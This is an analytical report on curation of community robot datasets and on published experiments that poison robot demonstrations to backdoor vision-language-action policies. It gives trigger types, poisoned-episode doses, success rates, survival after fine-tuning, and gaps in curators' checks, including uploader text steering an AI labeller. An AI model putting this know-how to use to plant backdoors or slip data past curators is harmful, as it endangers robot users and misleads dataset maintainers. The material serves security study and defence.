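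justinstrong describes the full run of 15,000 steps on eight cloud GPUs as a target and reports no attempt to run the policy on an arm. There is also no second model trained without the caps, so the case for them rests on the memorisation report and the SmolVLA study. The write-up has other signs of haste. It claims that no generalist VLA exists for these arms, which overlooks SmolVLA, and then credits SmolVLA's training recipe in the acknowledgements. The index of selected episodes is still useful, because anyone can download it and train on the same 50 hours.

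### An AI judge for 981 datasets

mcobzarenco built a larger collection, community_curated_v0, on 2 August 2026. It has 981 datasets with 52,507 episodes, about 229 hours in all. According to *Survey*, these came from a crawl of 1,242 datasets. The collection is training data for a project called Fontaine, which develops policies for the SO-101 and has a blog full of detailed test reports. The posts often refer to an "owner" who requests tests and approves changes, so an AI agent probably writes many of them.

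The crawl accepted only recordings with six state and six action values at 30 frames a second. Mechanical filters then screened individual episodes, and the Opus judge made a complete pass. These steps removed about a fifth of the datasets and a third of the frames. The larger loss of frames suggests that the filters removed individual episodes as well as whole datasets. Ai2's gate for MolmoAct2 could not remove individual episodes.

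*Survey* gives the totals before and after filtering but not the number each step removed, so the judge may have rejected thousands of episodes or hardly any. It also lists the judge's outputs but not its prompt. Claru's *Community Curated v0*, a catalogue entry for the collection, adds that the annotations include verdicts and task instructions.

The judge labeled individual frames for progress, holding and visibility. In a recording of an arm putting a brick in a bowl, progress should rise towards the end, and holding should be true from the grasp until the release. If the arm drops the brick halfway, holding should become false at that moment. These labels are much more detailed than MolmoAct2's single success score per episode. The judge also divided tasks into subgoals and tagged each camera by type, a job the SmolVLA team did by hand.

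The judge seems to have labelled only some of the frames. The project's test set has 25,800 frames, and the Fontaine blog's *Reports* (2026) mention judge labels for about 9,000 of them. Opus presumably looked at a sample of frames from each video, so it could miss brief events.

### How accurate the judge was

The Fontaine blog calls the judge's labels "weak," the usual machine learning term for labels from an imperfect automatic source. The project trained its own policies to predict these labels, and the published checks measure how well those policies agree with the judge on episodes held out of training.

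| Label | Earlier policy | Later policy |
|---|---|---|
| Holding, agreement | 81.4% | 91.5% |
| Progress, average error | 0.063 | 0.060 |
| Events, agreement | 87.9% | 85.8% |
| Visibility, agreement | 31.6% | 82.2% |

These figures show that the labels are regular enough for another model to learn, but not that they are correct. If Opus tended to mark a brick as held whenever the gripper closed near it, a policy trained on its labels would learn the same error, and its predictions would still match the labels. The visibility score rose mainly because the later policy uses a different VLM, so the score depends heavily on which policy makes the predictions.

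The agreement on events is high largely because events are rare. The judge marked an event, such as a release, a blurred picture or an idle arm, in only 1,145 of 8,987 frames. A policy that always answered "none" would agree with the judge 87% of the time, slightly more than the later policy did. In frames where the judge had marked an event, the policy reported one 40% of the time. It also reported 604 events that the judge had not marked, some of which the judge may have missed. None of these tests compares the judge's labels with a person's. Labelling a few hundred frames by hand would give a rough error rate for the judge.

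### What the judge left in

Later checks found faults that looking at frames could not reveal. The Fontaine blog's *Amendment proposal* (2026) reports that 524 test episodes had exact copies in the training data under other repository names, with identical actions and joint positions. These episodes accounted for 2,096 of the 17,204 frames in the main test (12%), so the model had in effect been trained on the answers for those frames. The copies probably arose when people re-uploaded each other's datasets. The project had removed duplicates by comparing repository names, which misses renamed copies that are easy to find by comparing the numbers in the tables.

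Duplicates also weaken a contributor cap, because recordings copied to another person's account count as that person's work.

The blog proposed removing corrupt episodes from the test set as well. One known fault occurs when a joint turns past 180 degrees. A 2-degree movement from 179 to −179 degrees appears in the table as a 358-degree jump, although the video looks normal. A policy trained on this data would learn to command a violent swing.

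In a later post, the Fontaine blog describes a screen for jumps of every kind across the whole collection. It compares each movement with the fastest ones in 57 trusted episodes from the project's own SO-101:

r(t) = max over joints j of |aⱼ(t) − aⱼ(t−1)| / qⱼ

Here aⱼ(t) is the commanded position of joint j at frame t, and qⱼ is the change per frame that joint j exceeded only once in a thousand frames of the trusted recordings. These limits run from 3.3 to 11 degrees for the five arm joints. A 358-degree jump would score at least 32, while a normal movement scores below 1. The screen needs no images or AI model, so running it on 24.8 million frames takes little compute. But the limits come from about 20 minutes of recording on one arm, and a faster operator could exceed them in good demonstrations.

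### Policies trained on the collection

The project compares its policies mostly by how closely they predict the recorded movements, without running a robot. On the 25,800 test frames, its best policy at the time predicted the next second of joint positions with an average error of 3.90. A baseline that assumes the arm stays still had an error of 8.32. The SO-100/101 version of MolmoAct2 did worse than the baseline, at 13.87.

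The comparison favors Fontaine's policy, which had trained on other episodes from the same datasets. MolmoAct2 had trained on 245 of the 878 datasets in the test. Its error on those was 7.00, slightly better than the baseline, compared with 16.97 on the others. The Fontaine blog describes MolmoAct2's predictions as sensible movements in the wrong part of the workspace. A difference in joint calibration would produce this pattern, and MolmoAct2's training data uses an older calibration than current versions of LeRobot. The test results may therefore reflect inconsistent joint numbers on the Hub as much as the model's performance.

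The overlap of 245 datasets is surprisingly small, given that Ai2 and mcobzarenco both filtered public SO recordings. Only 28% of the datasets in Fontaine's test also appear on Ai2's list. Either the two sets of filters kept different uploads from a similar pool, or the teams started from different parts of the Hub. Copies under new names would hide some of the overlap.

The judge's labels seem to have been little help when the policy was running. When the project had its best policy write out the progress, holding and other labels before predicting a movement, the average error rose slightly, from 5.78 to 5.83. The comparison doesn't show whether learning to predict the labels helped during training.

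The project then tried its policies in a simulator, where an SO-101 had to move a small toy boat onto a disk. According to a Fontaine blog post, the project planned to run the best policy from 100 starting positions and check whether the simulator ranked earlier versions in the same order as their prediction errors did. It dropped the earlier versions before finishing, so it never made that check. Five policies made 100 attempts each, and all 500 failed. Simulated pictures differ from the recordings the policies had learned from, so the policies might do better on a real arm. Still, the result is a reason not to read much into low prediction errors.

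### Simulated recordings in the pool

Simulated data is also a problem among the candidate datasets. When mcobzarenco searched the Hub again on 9 August, 484 datasets uploaded since January matched the collection's rules, with 75,451 episodes and about 303 hours of recording. That is more than all of community_curated_v0, whose sources stop at the end of 2025, but a "sizable minority" of the new material came from simulators.

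*Survey* names several of these uploads. One has 11,000 episodes of picking up a cube in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. Another has 5,000 episodes with household objects, and a third group has at least 1,800. If all of them are among the new matching uploads, they make up about 24% of the episodes. The new datasets average 156 episodes, compared with about 31 for the older ones. Simulation is probably one reason, since a program can produce thousands of episodes overnight.

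The collection's rules can't keep out simulated data. A simulated SO-101 has the same six joints as a real one, and popular simulators now save directly in the LeRobot format. In one of them, leIsaac, a person moves a real leader arm to control a simulated follower, so the movements come from a human and only the images are artificial. *Survey* therefore concludes that any new crawl needs a filter to tell real recordings from simulated ones.

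Simulated episodes can be useful, and NVIDIA's robotics course trains policies on a mix of real and simulated SO-101 recordings. Adding them unknowingly and in bulk is risky because a simulator repeats the same small errors in friction, lighting and camera noise across thousands of episodes. A contributor cap like justinstrong's would reduce this risk without anyone having to detect the simulated episodes, by cutting the 11,000-episode upload to 200.

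Fontaine's attempts to improve its simulator suggest how a filter might work and how it might fail. The project passed simulated and real pictures through its policy's vision model and measured how far each one lay from known real pictures. Given one simulated and one real picture from the camera above the table, the simulated one was further away about 89% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. The project then made the simulator more realistic. Pasting the simulated arms onto photographs of the real table and varying the scene lowered the figure to 71%, and adding pictures of the real clutter lowered it to 56%.

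A curator would have a harder job than Fontaine did, because Fontaine's comparisons used real pictures of the same table, while the Hub has recordings from thousands of different rooms. Most people who upload simulated data say so, and some include "sim" or the simulator's name in the dataset name. Checking names and descriptions would catch many of these datasets with almost no effort, but it would miss uploads like the 11,000-episode one, which is called "so101_pick_cube".

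## Experiments that poison robot demonstrations

Researchers have deliberately added bad episodes to training sets to find out how many it takes to give a robot policy a backdoor, whereas simulated episodes usually get into community pools by accident.

An uploader controls only their own recordings, but many published attacks also assume control of the model, the other training data or the way the training program updates the weights. Four experiments are closer to an uploader's position. Three used SmolVLA, and two of those ran on real SO-101 arms.

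### Three poisoned episodes among 323

The closest experiment is in *!Imperio, smolVLA* (Bühler and Schutera, 2026). They used LeRobot to record 400 episodes of an SO-101 putting a blue Lego brick on a black square, and trained SmolVLA on 320 of them. They then continued training three versions of the model, with zero, one and three poisoned episodes added. The trigger was an unusual word in the instruction. If the backdoor worked, the arm would ignore the brick and move to a fixed position.

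Each version made 120 attempts on the real arm, 30 with an ordinary instruction and 90 with the trigger word somewhere in it. An attempt succeeded if the brick was in the square within 30 seconds.

| Poisoned episodes | Success, ordinary instruction | Success, trigger word included |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | About 50% | 27.8% |
| 1 | About 50% | 6.7% |
| 3 | About 50% | 0% |

Testing the poisoned models with ordinary instructions would not have revealed the poisoning. With three poisoned episodes, the trigger word stopped the robot every time, and the robot's movements matched those the poisoned episodes had taught. The word worked whether it came at the beginning, middle or end of the instruction.

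The unpoisoned model also did worse when the strange word appeared, so the effect of a single poisoned episode is smaller than it first looks. With the word present, the unpoisoned model succeeded 27.8% of the time (about 25 in 90), and the model trained with one poisoned episode succeeded 6.7% of the time (about 6 in 90). That is still a large drop, but Bühler and Schutera trained only one model at each dose, so some of the difference could come from chance in training.

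They also measured how closely each model's predicted movements matched 80 recordings that it had not trained on. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model with one poisoned episode in its training data scored 0.94 both with and without the trigger word, even though it almost never finished the task when the word was there. A test of prediction error, such as Fontaine's, could therefore miss a backdoor like this one even if someone happened to type the trigger word.

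In this set-up, one experienced operator recorded all the clean episodes on one bench for one task, and the poisoned episodes went into the last round of training before the test. A community uploader's episodes would instead enter a pool of hundreds of datasets, usually at an earlier stage of training.

### Starting positions and objects

The other experiment on real arms is in *State Backdoor* (2026), by Guo, Jiang and colleagues. They poisoned 10% of the training data for five policies: SmolVLA, ACT, π0, OpenVLA and a diffusion policy, which turns random noise into movements much as flow matching does. They used an SO-101 and five tasks, including opening a drawer and pushing a tennis ball, with 100 recordings of each. The trigger was a starting arm position slightly different from the usual one. They counted an attack as successful if the robot then failed.

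Averaged over the tasks, the poisoned SmolVLA failed 91% of the time when the trigger was present. Without the trigger, it completed 89% of attempts, compared with 91% for an unpoisoned SmolVLA. Results for the other policies were similar. The researchers used a stand-in model to prepare the poisoned data, and the attack worked about equally well whichever model they used. This makes an attack by a stranger more plausible, because an uploader doesn't know what a curator will train.

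Some of Guo and colleagues' numbers are hard to accept as they stand. They report 100 trials per task, but 100 pass-or-fail trials can't produce 91.7%, so the averages must include something the paper leaves out. Their unpoisoned SmolVLA also inserted a peg into a hole in 93% of attempts, while two university groups measured overall success of 26% to 33% for SmolVLA on SO-101 arms. The tasks differ, but inserting a peg is not an easy one.

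The trigger also suits an uploader poorly. Guo and colleagues imagine a maintenance technician who can set the arm's starting position. Someone who has only uploaded a dataset cannot set it, so the trigger would work only if a user's arm happened to start there.

An object on the table is a more natural trigger for an uploader, because it can turn up in a home without anyone planting it. In *Goal-oriented Backdoor Attack against Vision-Language-Action Models via Physical Objects*, Zhou, Xiao and colleagues (2025) assume that the attacker only publishes a poisoned dataset online. They tested their attack, GoBA, on π0 and OpenVLA in LIBERO's simulated tasks, with 10% of the demonstrations poisoned. The attack was meant to make the robot pick up a particular object whenever it was in view and put it somewhere else, whatever the user had asked for.

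π0 did this in 97.0% of triggered trials and OpenVLA in 58.4%. In most of the remaining OpenVLA trials, the arm tried to move the object and failed, so it had apparently learned the goal but was too clumsy to achieve it. Both models did as well as their unpoisoned versions when the object was absent. The experiment shows that poisoned demonstrations can teach a complete alternative task, where the other two only made the robot fail. A user watching an arm tidy away the wrong object might well blame a misunderstood instruction.

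GoBA's main results come from a simulator, where lighting and camera angles vary much less than in people's homes. Guo and colleagues found some evidence that this matters when they repeated the attack from *BadVLA* (2025), which also relies on something the camera sees. It succeeded against SmolVLA in 83% to 87% of simulated trials but only 54% to 71% of trials on a real arm. However, the real tasks differed from the simulated ones, and Guo and colleagues had an incentive to find this result because their own attack doesn't depend on the camera.

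Two other projects mix poisoned demonstrations into the training data. *AttackVLA* (2025) includes an attack meant to make the robot carry out a long sequence of chosen movements. Its trigger combines something in the picture with something in the instruction, so an uploader would need both to occur together. In *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation* (2026), the trigger is an object away from the work area, and the policy trains on the mixed data with its normal settings, as it would if a curator had accepted the data.

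Each group of LIBERO tasks in GoBA's experiments has 500 clean demonstrations, all from the same simulated world, so poisoning 10% of the training set means adding about 55 poisoned ones. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) treats GoBA as proof that sparse bad demonstrations in "massive datasets" can hijack a policy, but GoBA's training sets were not massive.

### Comparing the results

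In the fourth test, reported in *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off*, Syeda and Elmahallawy (2026) re-ran earlier attacks on SmolVLA with two LeRobot datasets from SO arms. They poisoned 20% of the data for Guo and colleagues' attack and judged the model's predictions on recorded frames, without moving a robot.

| Experiment | Policy | Poisoned share | Trigger | Ordinary success | Attack success | Robot |
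|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bühler and Schutera | SmolVLA | 0.9% | Word | About 50% | 100% | SO-101 |
| Guo and colleagues | SmolVLA | 10% | Starting position | 89% | 91% | SO-101 |
| Zhou, Xiao and colleagues | π0 | 10% | Object | 95% | 97% | Simulated |
| Zhou, Xiao and colleagues | OpenVLA | 10% | Object | 80% | 58% | Simulated |
| Syeda and Elmahallawy | SmolVLA | 20% | Starting position | 82% and 91% | 74% and 86% | None |

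The definition of attack success differs in almost every row. Guo and colleagues count any failure, including failures that an unpoisoned model would also have had. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues count only completion of the attacker's task, which is much harder to achieve. Syeda and Elmahallawy count how often the first predicted movement lands close to the one the poisoned data taught.

The *BadVLA* measure makes comparisons fairer by allowing for the unpoisoned model's own failures:

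ASR = min(1, (1 − Pₜ / Cₜ) × Pₙ / Cₙ)

P is the poisoned model's success rate and C is a clean model's, with the trigger (t) and without it (n). The first factor measures how much of the clean model's success the trigger destroys. The second lowers the score if poisoning has damaged the model's ordinary behaviour. For Bühler and Schutera's results, the formula gives about 76% with one poisoned episode and 100% with three.

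### Attacks that need more than an upload

*BadVLA* describes an attack that a dataset uploader couldn't carry out, because the attacker also designs the training procedure. In Zhou, Xiao and colleagues' comparison, the attack scored 96% to 98% on LIBERO. TrojanRobot, which Guo and colleagues compared with their own attack, goes further and inserts an extra component into the model.

*Inject Once Survive Later* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) presents INFUSE, in which the attacker changes a base model's weights before publishing it. In *Sparse Poison, Strong Hijack* (2026), only five of the 500 training demonstrations (1%) are poisoned, but the attacker also controls how the model learns from the poisoned ones.

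These attacks are a good reason to be careful with finished models from strangers, which anyone can also upload to the Hub. But a high success rate from *BadVLA* or INFUSE shouldn't count as evidence that a poisoned community dataset would work against a curator who downloads the recordings and trains on them with trusted code.

### How much poisoned data it takes

The smallest dose known to have worked fully on a real SO-101 is three poisoned episodes among 323, in Bühler and Schutera's test. Other attacks have done worse with small doses. Syeda and Elmahallawy tested two with only 2% poisoned data, the same share as in the original papers, and count both as failures. SilentDrift, which shifts the arm gradually off course, scored 0% on both datasets. The targeted attack from *TabVLA* (Xu, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) scored 38% and 73%, but the poisoned model also made the attacker's movement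 in 14% and 44% of frames with no trigger.

Poisoning 2% of the data may have meant poisoning a single episode. The instructions in the two datasets match tasks that Shukor and colleagues used to test SmolVLA, and they recorded 50 demonstrations for each of their three main tasks, so these datasets may also have 50 each. Poisoning more data didn't guarantee success. With 20% poisoned data, the *BadVLA* attack scored 82% on one dataset and 38% on the other.

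It isn't clear whether the share or the number of poisoned episodes matters more, and the answer makes a large difference for a pooled dataset. Bühler and Schutera calculate that 1% of SmolVLA's 22,900 training episodes would be about 230. The 10% share that Guo and colleagues used would be nearly 2,300 episodes, more than almost any single contributor has supplied to Hugging Face's collections. But Bühler and Schutera cite research on language models in which about 250 poisoned samples were enough for models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters. If robot policies behave the same way, the number needed would grow much more slowly than the pool, or hardly at all.

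Poisoning may be easier in some ways and harder in others when the training data is a pool of datasets. A model trained on one small dataset sees each episode many times. Bühler and Schutera ran 40,000 steps on about 80 minutes of recordings. That would be about 18 passes through the data at 30 frames a second and 64 samples a step, but they don't report either setting, so the true number could be quite different. SmolVLA's pretraining made about five passes through its data.

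Clean recordings that show the same object could also weaken a trigger. A rubber duck might work poorly, for example, because the v3 collection includes 3,200 duck-grasping episodes from Loki0929 in which the arm behaves normally with ducks in view. On the other hand, a pool covers so many tasks that a poisoned dataset might be one of very few showing a particular task, with little clean data to contradict it. None of the four experiments varied the size or variety of the clean data, so they can't show which effect is stronger.

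### What survives fine-tuning

People who use a model pretrained on community data often fine-tune it on their own recordings, which would normally contain no poison. In Zhou, Wei and colleagues' tests, fine-tuning on clean data cut the attack success rate of a simple visual backdoor to 7.8% and that of *BadVLA* to 31.7%, but INFUSE still succeeded 95.3% of the time. On a real Franka arm, the success rates after fine-tuning were 36.6% for *BadVLA* and 79.8% for INFUSE.

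As would happen with a community pool, the poisoning in these tests came before the clean fine-tuning. The researchers put the backdoors into OpenVLA while training it on 90 simulated tasks, then fine-tuned it on clean demonstrations of other tasks. The simple backdoor, modelled on BadNet, an early attack on image classifiers, is probably the closest of the three to what an uploader could do, because it relies on altered data and not on special treatment of the weights. INFUSE survives fine-tuning because the attacker writes the backdoor only into the parts of the model that fine-tuning barely changes.

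Zhou, Wei and colleagues found that the vision and language parts of OpenVLA changed 100 to 1,000 times less during fine-tuning than the part that produces movements. They compared three ways of inserting the backdoor:

| Parts of the model with the backdoor | Attack success after clean fine-tuning |
|---|---|
| Those that fine-tuning changes most | 10.8% |
| The whole model | 42.2% |
| Those that fine-tuning changes least | 95.3% |

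This comparison suggests that how a team trains on community data affects how long a backdoor would last. Training on the uploads could change only SmolVLA's action expert, so if SmolVLA behaves like OpenVLA, a backdoor there should fade quickly once a user fine-tunes the model. It could change all of MolmoAct2, a case closer to the second row. The comparison is rough because SmolVLA's action expert is a sizeable network and may retain more than OpenVLA's much simpler output layers.

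Guo and colleagues found a similar pattern on their SO-101 data. They proposed using their backdoor as a watermark to let dataset owners check whether a model had been trained on their data. The watermark was easy to detect after light fine-tuning but weakened as fine-tuning continued.

Fine-tuning doesn't protect people who run a model as released, such as the SO-100/101 version of MolmoAct2. Bühler and Schutera's experiment is more relevant to this case because they also tested the model right after its poisoned training.

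### Defences

Most of the defences researchers have tried come from image classification and have worked poorly. Guo and colleagues compressed the camera images to half their quality, which can destroy a subtle visual trigger. Their attack still succeeded 86% of the time, which is unsurprising since the trigger was the arm's position. Pruning, which removes part of the network to try to remove the backdoor, left attack success above 90% and damaged the robot's ordinary performance. Semantic Shield, which trains a model to focus on meaningful parts of an image, reduced attack success only from 90.0% to 89.7%.

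Compression didn't work much better against INFUSE, an attack that does use the camera. Zhou, Wei and colleagues reduced image quality to 20%, and the attack still succeeded 87.5% of the time. It succeeded 91.5% of the time when they added random noise to the images, and 90.4% when they reset a fifth of the model's modules. The trigger was an ordinary object, so a model that can recognise a mug in a poor picture can recognise the trigger too.

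Newer defences monitor the policy while it runs. *TrustVLA* (Fu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that poisoned models concentrate on a small part of the image when a visual trigger is present. Its system detects this concentration and covers up that part of the image. This reduced attack success on OpenVLA and π0.5 without harming ordinary tasks, and it requires no retraining. But the method works on visual triggers, so it probably wouldn't stop a trigger word or an unusual starting position.

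The industrial-arm study proposes another way of cleaning the picture, using trusted demonstrations to work out which objects matter for the task and filtering out the rest. *TMT* (2026) presents a detector designed for unseen tasks and considers three attacks. BadVLA makes the arm wander away from the objects, GoBA makes it carry off the wrong one, and DropVLA opens the gripper in the middle of a task. A detector that only looked for jerky or aimless movement would probably miss GoBA, whose movements are smooth.

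Checking the policy's output may be more promising for crude attacks. In Syeda and Elmahallawy's re-run, a standard outlier detector called Isolation Forest flagged 96% to 99% of the movements that Guo and colleagues' attack and *BadVLA* produced under the trigger. An owner could build such a detector from a robot's normal movements without knowing the trigger. The detector could stop the arm when it began to move abnormally, but it wouldn't remove the backdoor. Syeda and Elmahallawy's own attacks were much harder to detect this way, with rates as low as 1%.

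All of these defences act during or after training. None of them searches a dataset for poisoned episodes beforehand, which a curator would need. Bühler and Schutera tested no defence, but they suggest trying dataset auditing and the detection of abnormal movements next. They also ask how few poisoned episodes an auditor could still find as a dataset grows, and nobody has measured that for robot data.

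### The missing pooled experiment

The main gap in the evidence is that nobody appears to have poisoned a pooled LeRobot collection, trained a policy on it and measured the result. Each published experiment covers only part of this process. Bühler and Schutera used the relevant robot and model but only one clean dataset. Zhou, Wei and colleagues studied pretraining followed by clean fine-tuning and ran tests on a real arm, but their attacker controls the weights. Zhou, Xiao and colleagues studied the relevant kind of attacker but used very uniform data.

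A university group could run the missing test without putting anything harmful on the Hub. Hugging Face's v1 and v2 collections contain most of SmolVLA's pretraining data, and VLAb provides the training code. The group could make private copies of the data and add a different number of episodes with a harmless hidden behaviour, such as a wave, to each. It could then pretrain SmolVLA on each copy and test each model on a real arm before and after fine-tuning on 50 clean demonstrations. It would also need to test a model pretrained without the added episodes, because Bühler and Schutera's trigger word disrupted even an unpoisoned SmolVLA.

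## What a hostile upload could get past

Without an experiment on a real pool, what each team says it checked is the best guide to what would get through. The table below applies the checks used by the Hub and the five pooling efforts to five kinds of bad upload. "v3" is Hugging Face's largest pooled collection, the "π0.5 index" is justinstrong's capped selection from it, and "curated_v0" is mcobzarenco's AI-judged pool. An asterisk marks an inference from how a check works, where nobody reports testing it.

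| Bad upload | The Hub | SmolVLA | v3 | MolmoAct2 | π0.5 index | curated_v0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broken files | Might catch* | Might catch* | Catches many | Would catch | Would catch | Would catch most* |
| False or misleading instructions | Not examined | Might catch* | Not examined | Might catch* | Not examined | Might catch* |
| Failed or erratic demonstrations | Not examined | Might catch* | Not examined | Might catch | Not examined, apart from length | Might catch* |
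| Successful demonstrations with an unwanted behaviour tied to a rare cue | Not examined | Not examined | Not examined | Might catch* | Not examined, but the cap limits the amount | Might catch* |
| Data changed after inspection | Not examined, but the history keeps old versions | Not examined | The copy blocks the uploader's later changes* | Not examined | Might catch a change in length* | The copy blocks the uploader's later changes* |

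The checks are best at finding broken files, which a hostile uploader has the least reason to send, because a robot can't learn anything from a file that crashes the training program. The Hub's viewer shows an error when it can't read a dataset, but people can still publish and download the dataset. The page for *Lerobot Community Datasets v3* shows such an error because the viewer found tables in one part of the repository and video folders in others. The Hub still counted 4,818 downloads of the collection in a month.

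### Failures that got in under their own name

SmolVLA's training set probably includes failed demonstrations, even though their maker was open about the failures. The ten datasets on its list whose names end in "anomaly" all come from one account, kantine. Claru's catalogue entry *BotFails* describes a dataset by the same account for teaching systems to notice when a robot goes wrong, with 144 anomalous episodes across ten household and industrial tasks. These are probably the same recordings, since the account, subject and number of tasks all match.

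If they are, about 0.6% of SmolVLA's episodes showed a robot failing on purpose, not far below the 0.9% that Bühler and Schutera used to disable an SO-101 with a trigger word. kantine's failures had no trigger, and SmolVLA still did much better with the pool than without it, so they don't seem to have done great harm. A search for the word "anomaly" would have found them in seconds, but a hostile uploader would not label bad data so clearly. Even kantine's partner dataset of successful attempts, *domotic_setTheTable_expert*, has the tag "anomaly_detection" on its page, although kantine may have added it after the SmolVLA team downloaded the data.

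A dataset made up entirely of failures would probably not pass MolmoAct2's gate, since any three episodes would show one. Scattered failures are another matter. If three episodes in a dataset of 50 are bad and the gate picks its three at random, the chance that it picks at least one bad episode is

1 − (47 × 46 × 45) / (50 × 49 × 48) ≈ 17%

In the other 83% of cases, the VLM never scores a bad episode. It might also miss one that it does score.

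The hardest case in the table to detect is a dataset of successful demonstrations with a rare cue, such as an arm that does its job properly until a rubber duck appears. Ordinary uploads can have the same structure. At least seven datasets on SmolVLA's list, all from one account, have names beginning with "noticehuman", which suggests that the arm does something different when it sees a person. If so, a policy trained on them would learn a normal behaviour and an exception triggered by something in view, as it would from a backdoored dataset. The difference is the maker's intent, which none of the checks in the table can detect.

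MolmoAct2's gate or mcobzarenco's AI judge could still stop such a dataset if it happened to check an episode where the arm visibly failed to do what the label said. Neither compares an episode with the rest of its dataset to find out why it differs.

### Changes after the inspection

kantine's dataset of successful attempts has nine commits. Shukor and colleagues list it by name only, so a reader can't tell which version the team trained on. In this case the nine may all belong to the original upload, since the data, video and metadata folders date from about the same time. The list would look the same if the owner had replaced every video the following week.

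Copying the files, as Hugging Face did for v3, prevents this, but the copy can also change. In late August 2026, LeRobot's page on the Hub showed that v3 had changed 21 days earlier, almost certainly for an innocent reason. A user can't tell from the date whether the change affected the recordings or a line of the description. Anyone who follows justinstrong's instructions for rebuilding the π0.5 index clones whatever version of v3 is current. The index has a verified frame count for every episode, so a user who compared the counts would notice if an episode's length had changed, but not if the episode had been replaced with one of the same length.

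### What relabelling removes

The two large projects rewrote task descriptions because the originals were poor, but rewriting also blocks one kind of attack. In Bühler and Schutera's experiment, the backdoor depended on an unusual word in the instruction. If the labeller replaces that instruction with "Pick up the brick", the word never appears in the training data and the policy can't learn to react to it.

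v3 and the π0.5 index seem to offer no such protection, since neither team mentions rewriting anything. In the π0.5 project, the training program puts the uploader's sentence directly into the text that the policy reads, between the label "Task:" and the joint positions. A strange word typed by a hobbyist in 2025 would go straight through.

How well rewriting works depends on the labeller, which in both projects also reads the uploader's text. The prompt that Fang and colleagues used presents that text as fact by placing it after the words "The task is to". If the uploader's text is "put the brick in the bowl", the model may well describe the arm as having done so even when it put the brick down beside the bowl. The prompt includes the text in full, so anything else typed in that field also becomes part of the labeller's instructions.

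An unusual word in an upload could survive relabelling if the labeller copied it. SmolVLA's 30-character limit on labels leaves little room for that. MolmoAct2's labels can be up to 25 words long, and a model writing a label that long about one brick may reuse every word it was given.

Whether relabelling stops a visual trigger depends on whether the labeller labels each episode or the whole dataset. SmolVLA's method seems to give each dataset one label. If the arm waves in the three episodes where a duck is on the table, those episodes would go into training labelled "Put the brick in the bowl", as the attacker intended.

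MolmoAct2's labeller handles each episode separately, and an accurate one would label those three episodes "Wave at the camera". The policy would then learn to wave when asked, which is harmless. It might still link ducks with waving, because it never saw a duck without a wave, but the instruction would now explain the movement. Accurate labels for each episode therefore defend against this kind of poisoning better than Ai2 seems to have intended.

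Neither Fang and colleagues nor Shukor and colleagues report how accurate their labels are. A direct test would give the labeller a false description of each of a few hundred human-checked episodes and count how often it repeated the falsehood. *TOPReward* provides some indirect evidence that VLMs can resist a false statement, since the probability the models gave to "True" fell when the robot in the video had failed. But those models were prompted to judge whether a statement was true, while the labelling prompts present the description as true.

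An easy improvement would be to run the labeller a second time without the uploader's text and look at the episodes where the two labels disagree. For MolmoAct2's pool, this would mean sending the model about 990,000 more frames, since the 38,059 episodes have about 82,000 camera videos and the labeller reads 12 frames from each. Many disagreements would be harmless, as when the uploader wrote "Test run", but an uploader's sentence that made sense and didn't match the video would deserve a closer look.

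### One person with 500 episodes

If one person uploaded 500 episodes and all of them passed, they would amount to a little over two hours of footage at the average recording length in these pools. That amount would not look suspicious, because contributors such as Loki0929 have uploaded far more.

| Training set | Episodes | Share from this person |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA | About 22,900 | 2.2% |
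| MolmoAct2's SO recordings | 38,059 | 1.3% |
| v3 | 50,622 | 1.0% |
| π0.5 index without a contributor cap | 13,043 | 3.8% |
| π0.5 index with the 200-episode cap | 10,155 | 2.0% |

SmolVLA's pretraining used 200,000 steps of 256 examples, so about 1.1 million of its 51 million examples would come from this one person. In MolmoAct2's first two training stages, community recordings are 30% of the robot examples, and this person's share would be about 0.4%. It would rise to 1.3% in the last 100,000 steps for the SO-arm version, which use only community recordings.

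These percentages assume that all 500 episodes are poisoned. If the person hid 50 bad episodes among 450 good ones, the poisoned share of SmolVLA's set would be about 0.2%.

A cap helps most in the smallest pool, where one contributor has the most weight. Even there, it leaves that contributor with 2.0%, about the same share as in SmolVLA's uncapped set, which is more than twice the size. A cap also applies to accounts, so the same 500 episodes could get past it if they were split across ten accounts. Each account would have 50 episodes, which is below the limit and close to the π0.5 index's average of about 55 per contributor.

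### How serious the risk is

There are good reasons not to worry much about this. An uploader can't choose which training sets include a recording. Cadene and colleagues counted more than 9,000 datasets from SO arms, and eight months later Ai2 kept 1,222 datasets, so a typical dataset had perhaps a one-in-seven chance of being included. An included dataset would be a tiny part of the pool, whereas most of the successful attacks on robot policies poisoned 10% of the data. The SmolVLA and π0.5 teams froze the VLM, so the uploads couldn't change how those models recognise objects. Many users then fine-tune the model on their own clean recordings, which cut a simple backdoor's success rate to 7.8% in Zhou, Wei and colleagues' tests.

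The arms are also weak. An SO arm runs on small hobby servos, and justinstrong gives its price as $114. Someone whose arm starts moving unexpectedly can unplug it. An attacker who wanted to control strangers' robots could instead publish a finished model, which allows much stronger attacks than a dataset does.

Dilution is the best of these arguments, but a large pool is a strong defence only if an attack needs a fixed share of the data. Some research on language models suggests that it needs a fixed number of samples instead. The pool is also much smaller for any particular task. In the π0.5 index, three of the 215 task descriptions involve the Tower of Hanoi, and perhaps only one or two people recorded them. A policy asked to solve this puzzle would rely heavily on those few recordings, however large the whole collection is.

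Freezing the VLM would not block a trigger, because the rest of the model would still receive information about what is on the table, which is enough for a trigger to work. Ai2 never froze MolmoAct2's VLM. In the last stage of training, Fang and colleagues also removed the barrier that had kept the action expert's gradients from changing the VLM, because they had seen no consistent benefit from it.

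Fine-tuning protects SmolVLA users fairly well, and they have to do it anyway because the model is close to useless on a new task without it. But some of what the model learns from community data must survive fine-tuning, because SmolVLA scored higher with pretraining on that data than without it, even when both versions were fine-tuned on the same demonstrations. Useful habits are more likely to survive because the user's demonstrations reinforce them. Those demonstrations wouldn't reinforce a planted reaction to a duck, but if none of them includes a duck, they wouldn't directly contradict it either. Fine-tuning offers no protection to people who use MolmoAct2's SO-arm version as Ai2 recommends, which is without any fine-tuning.

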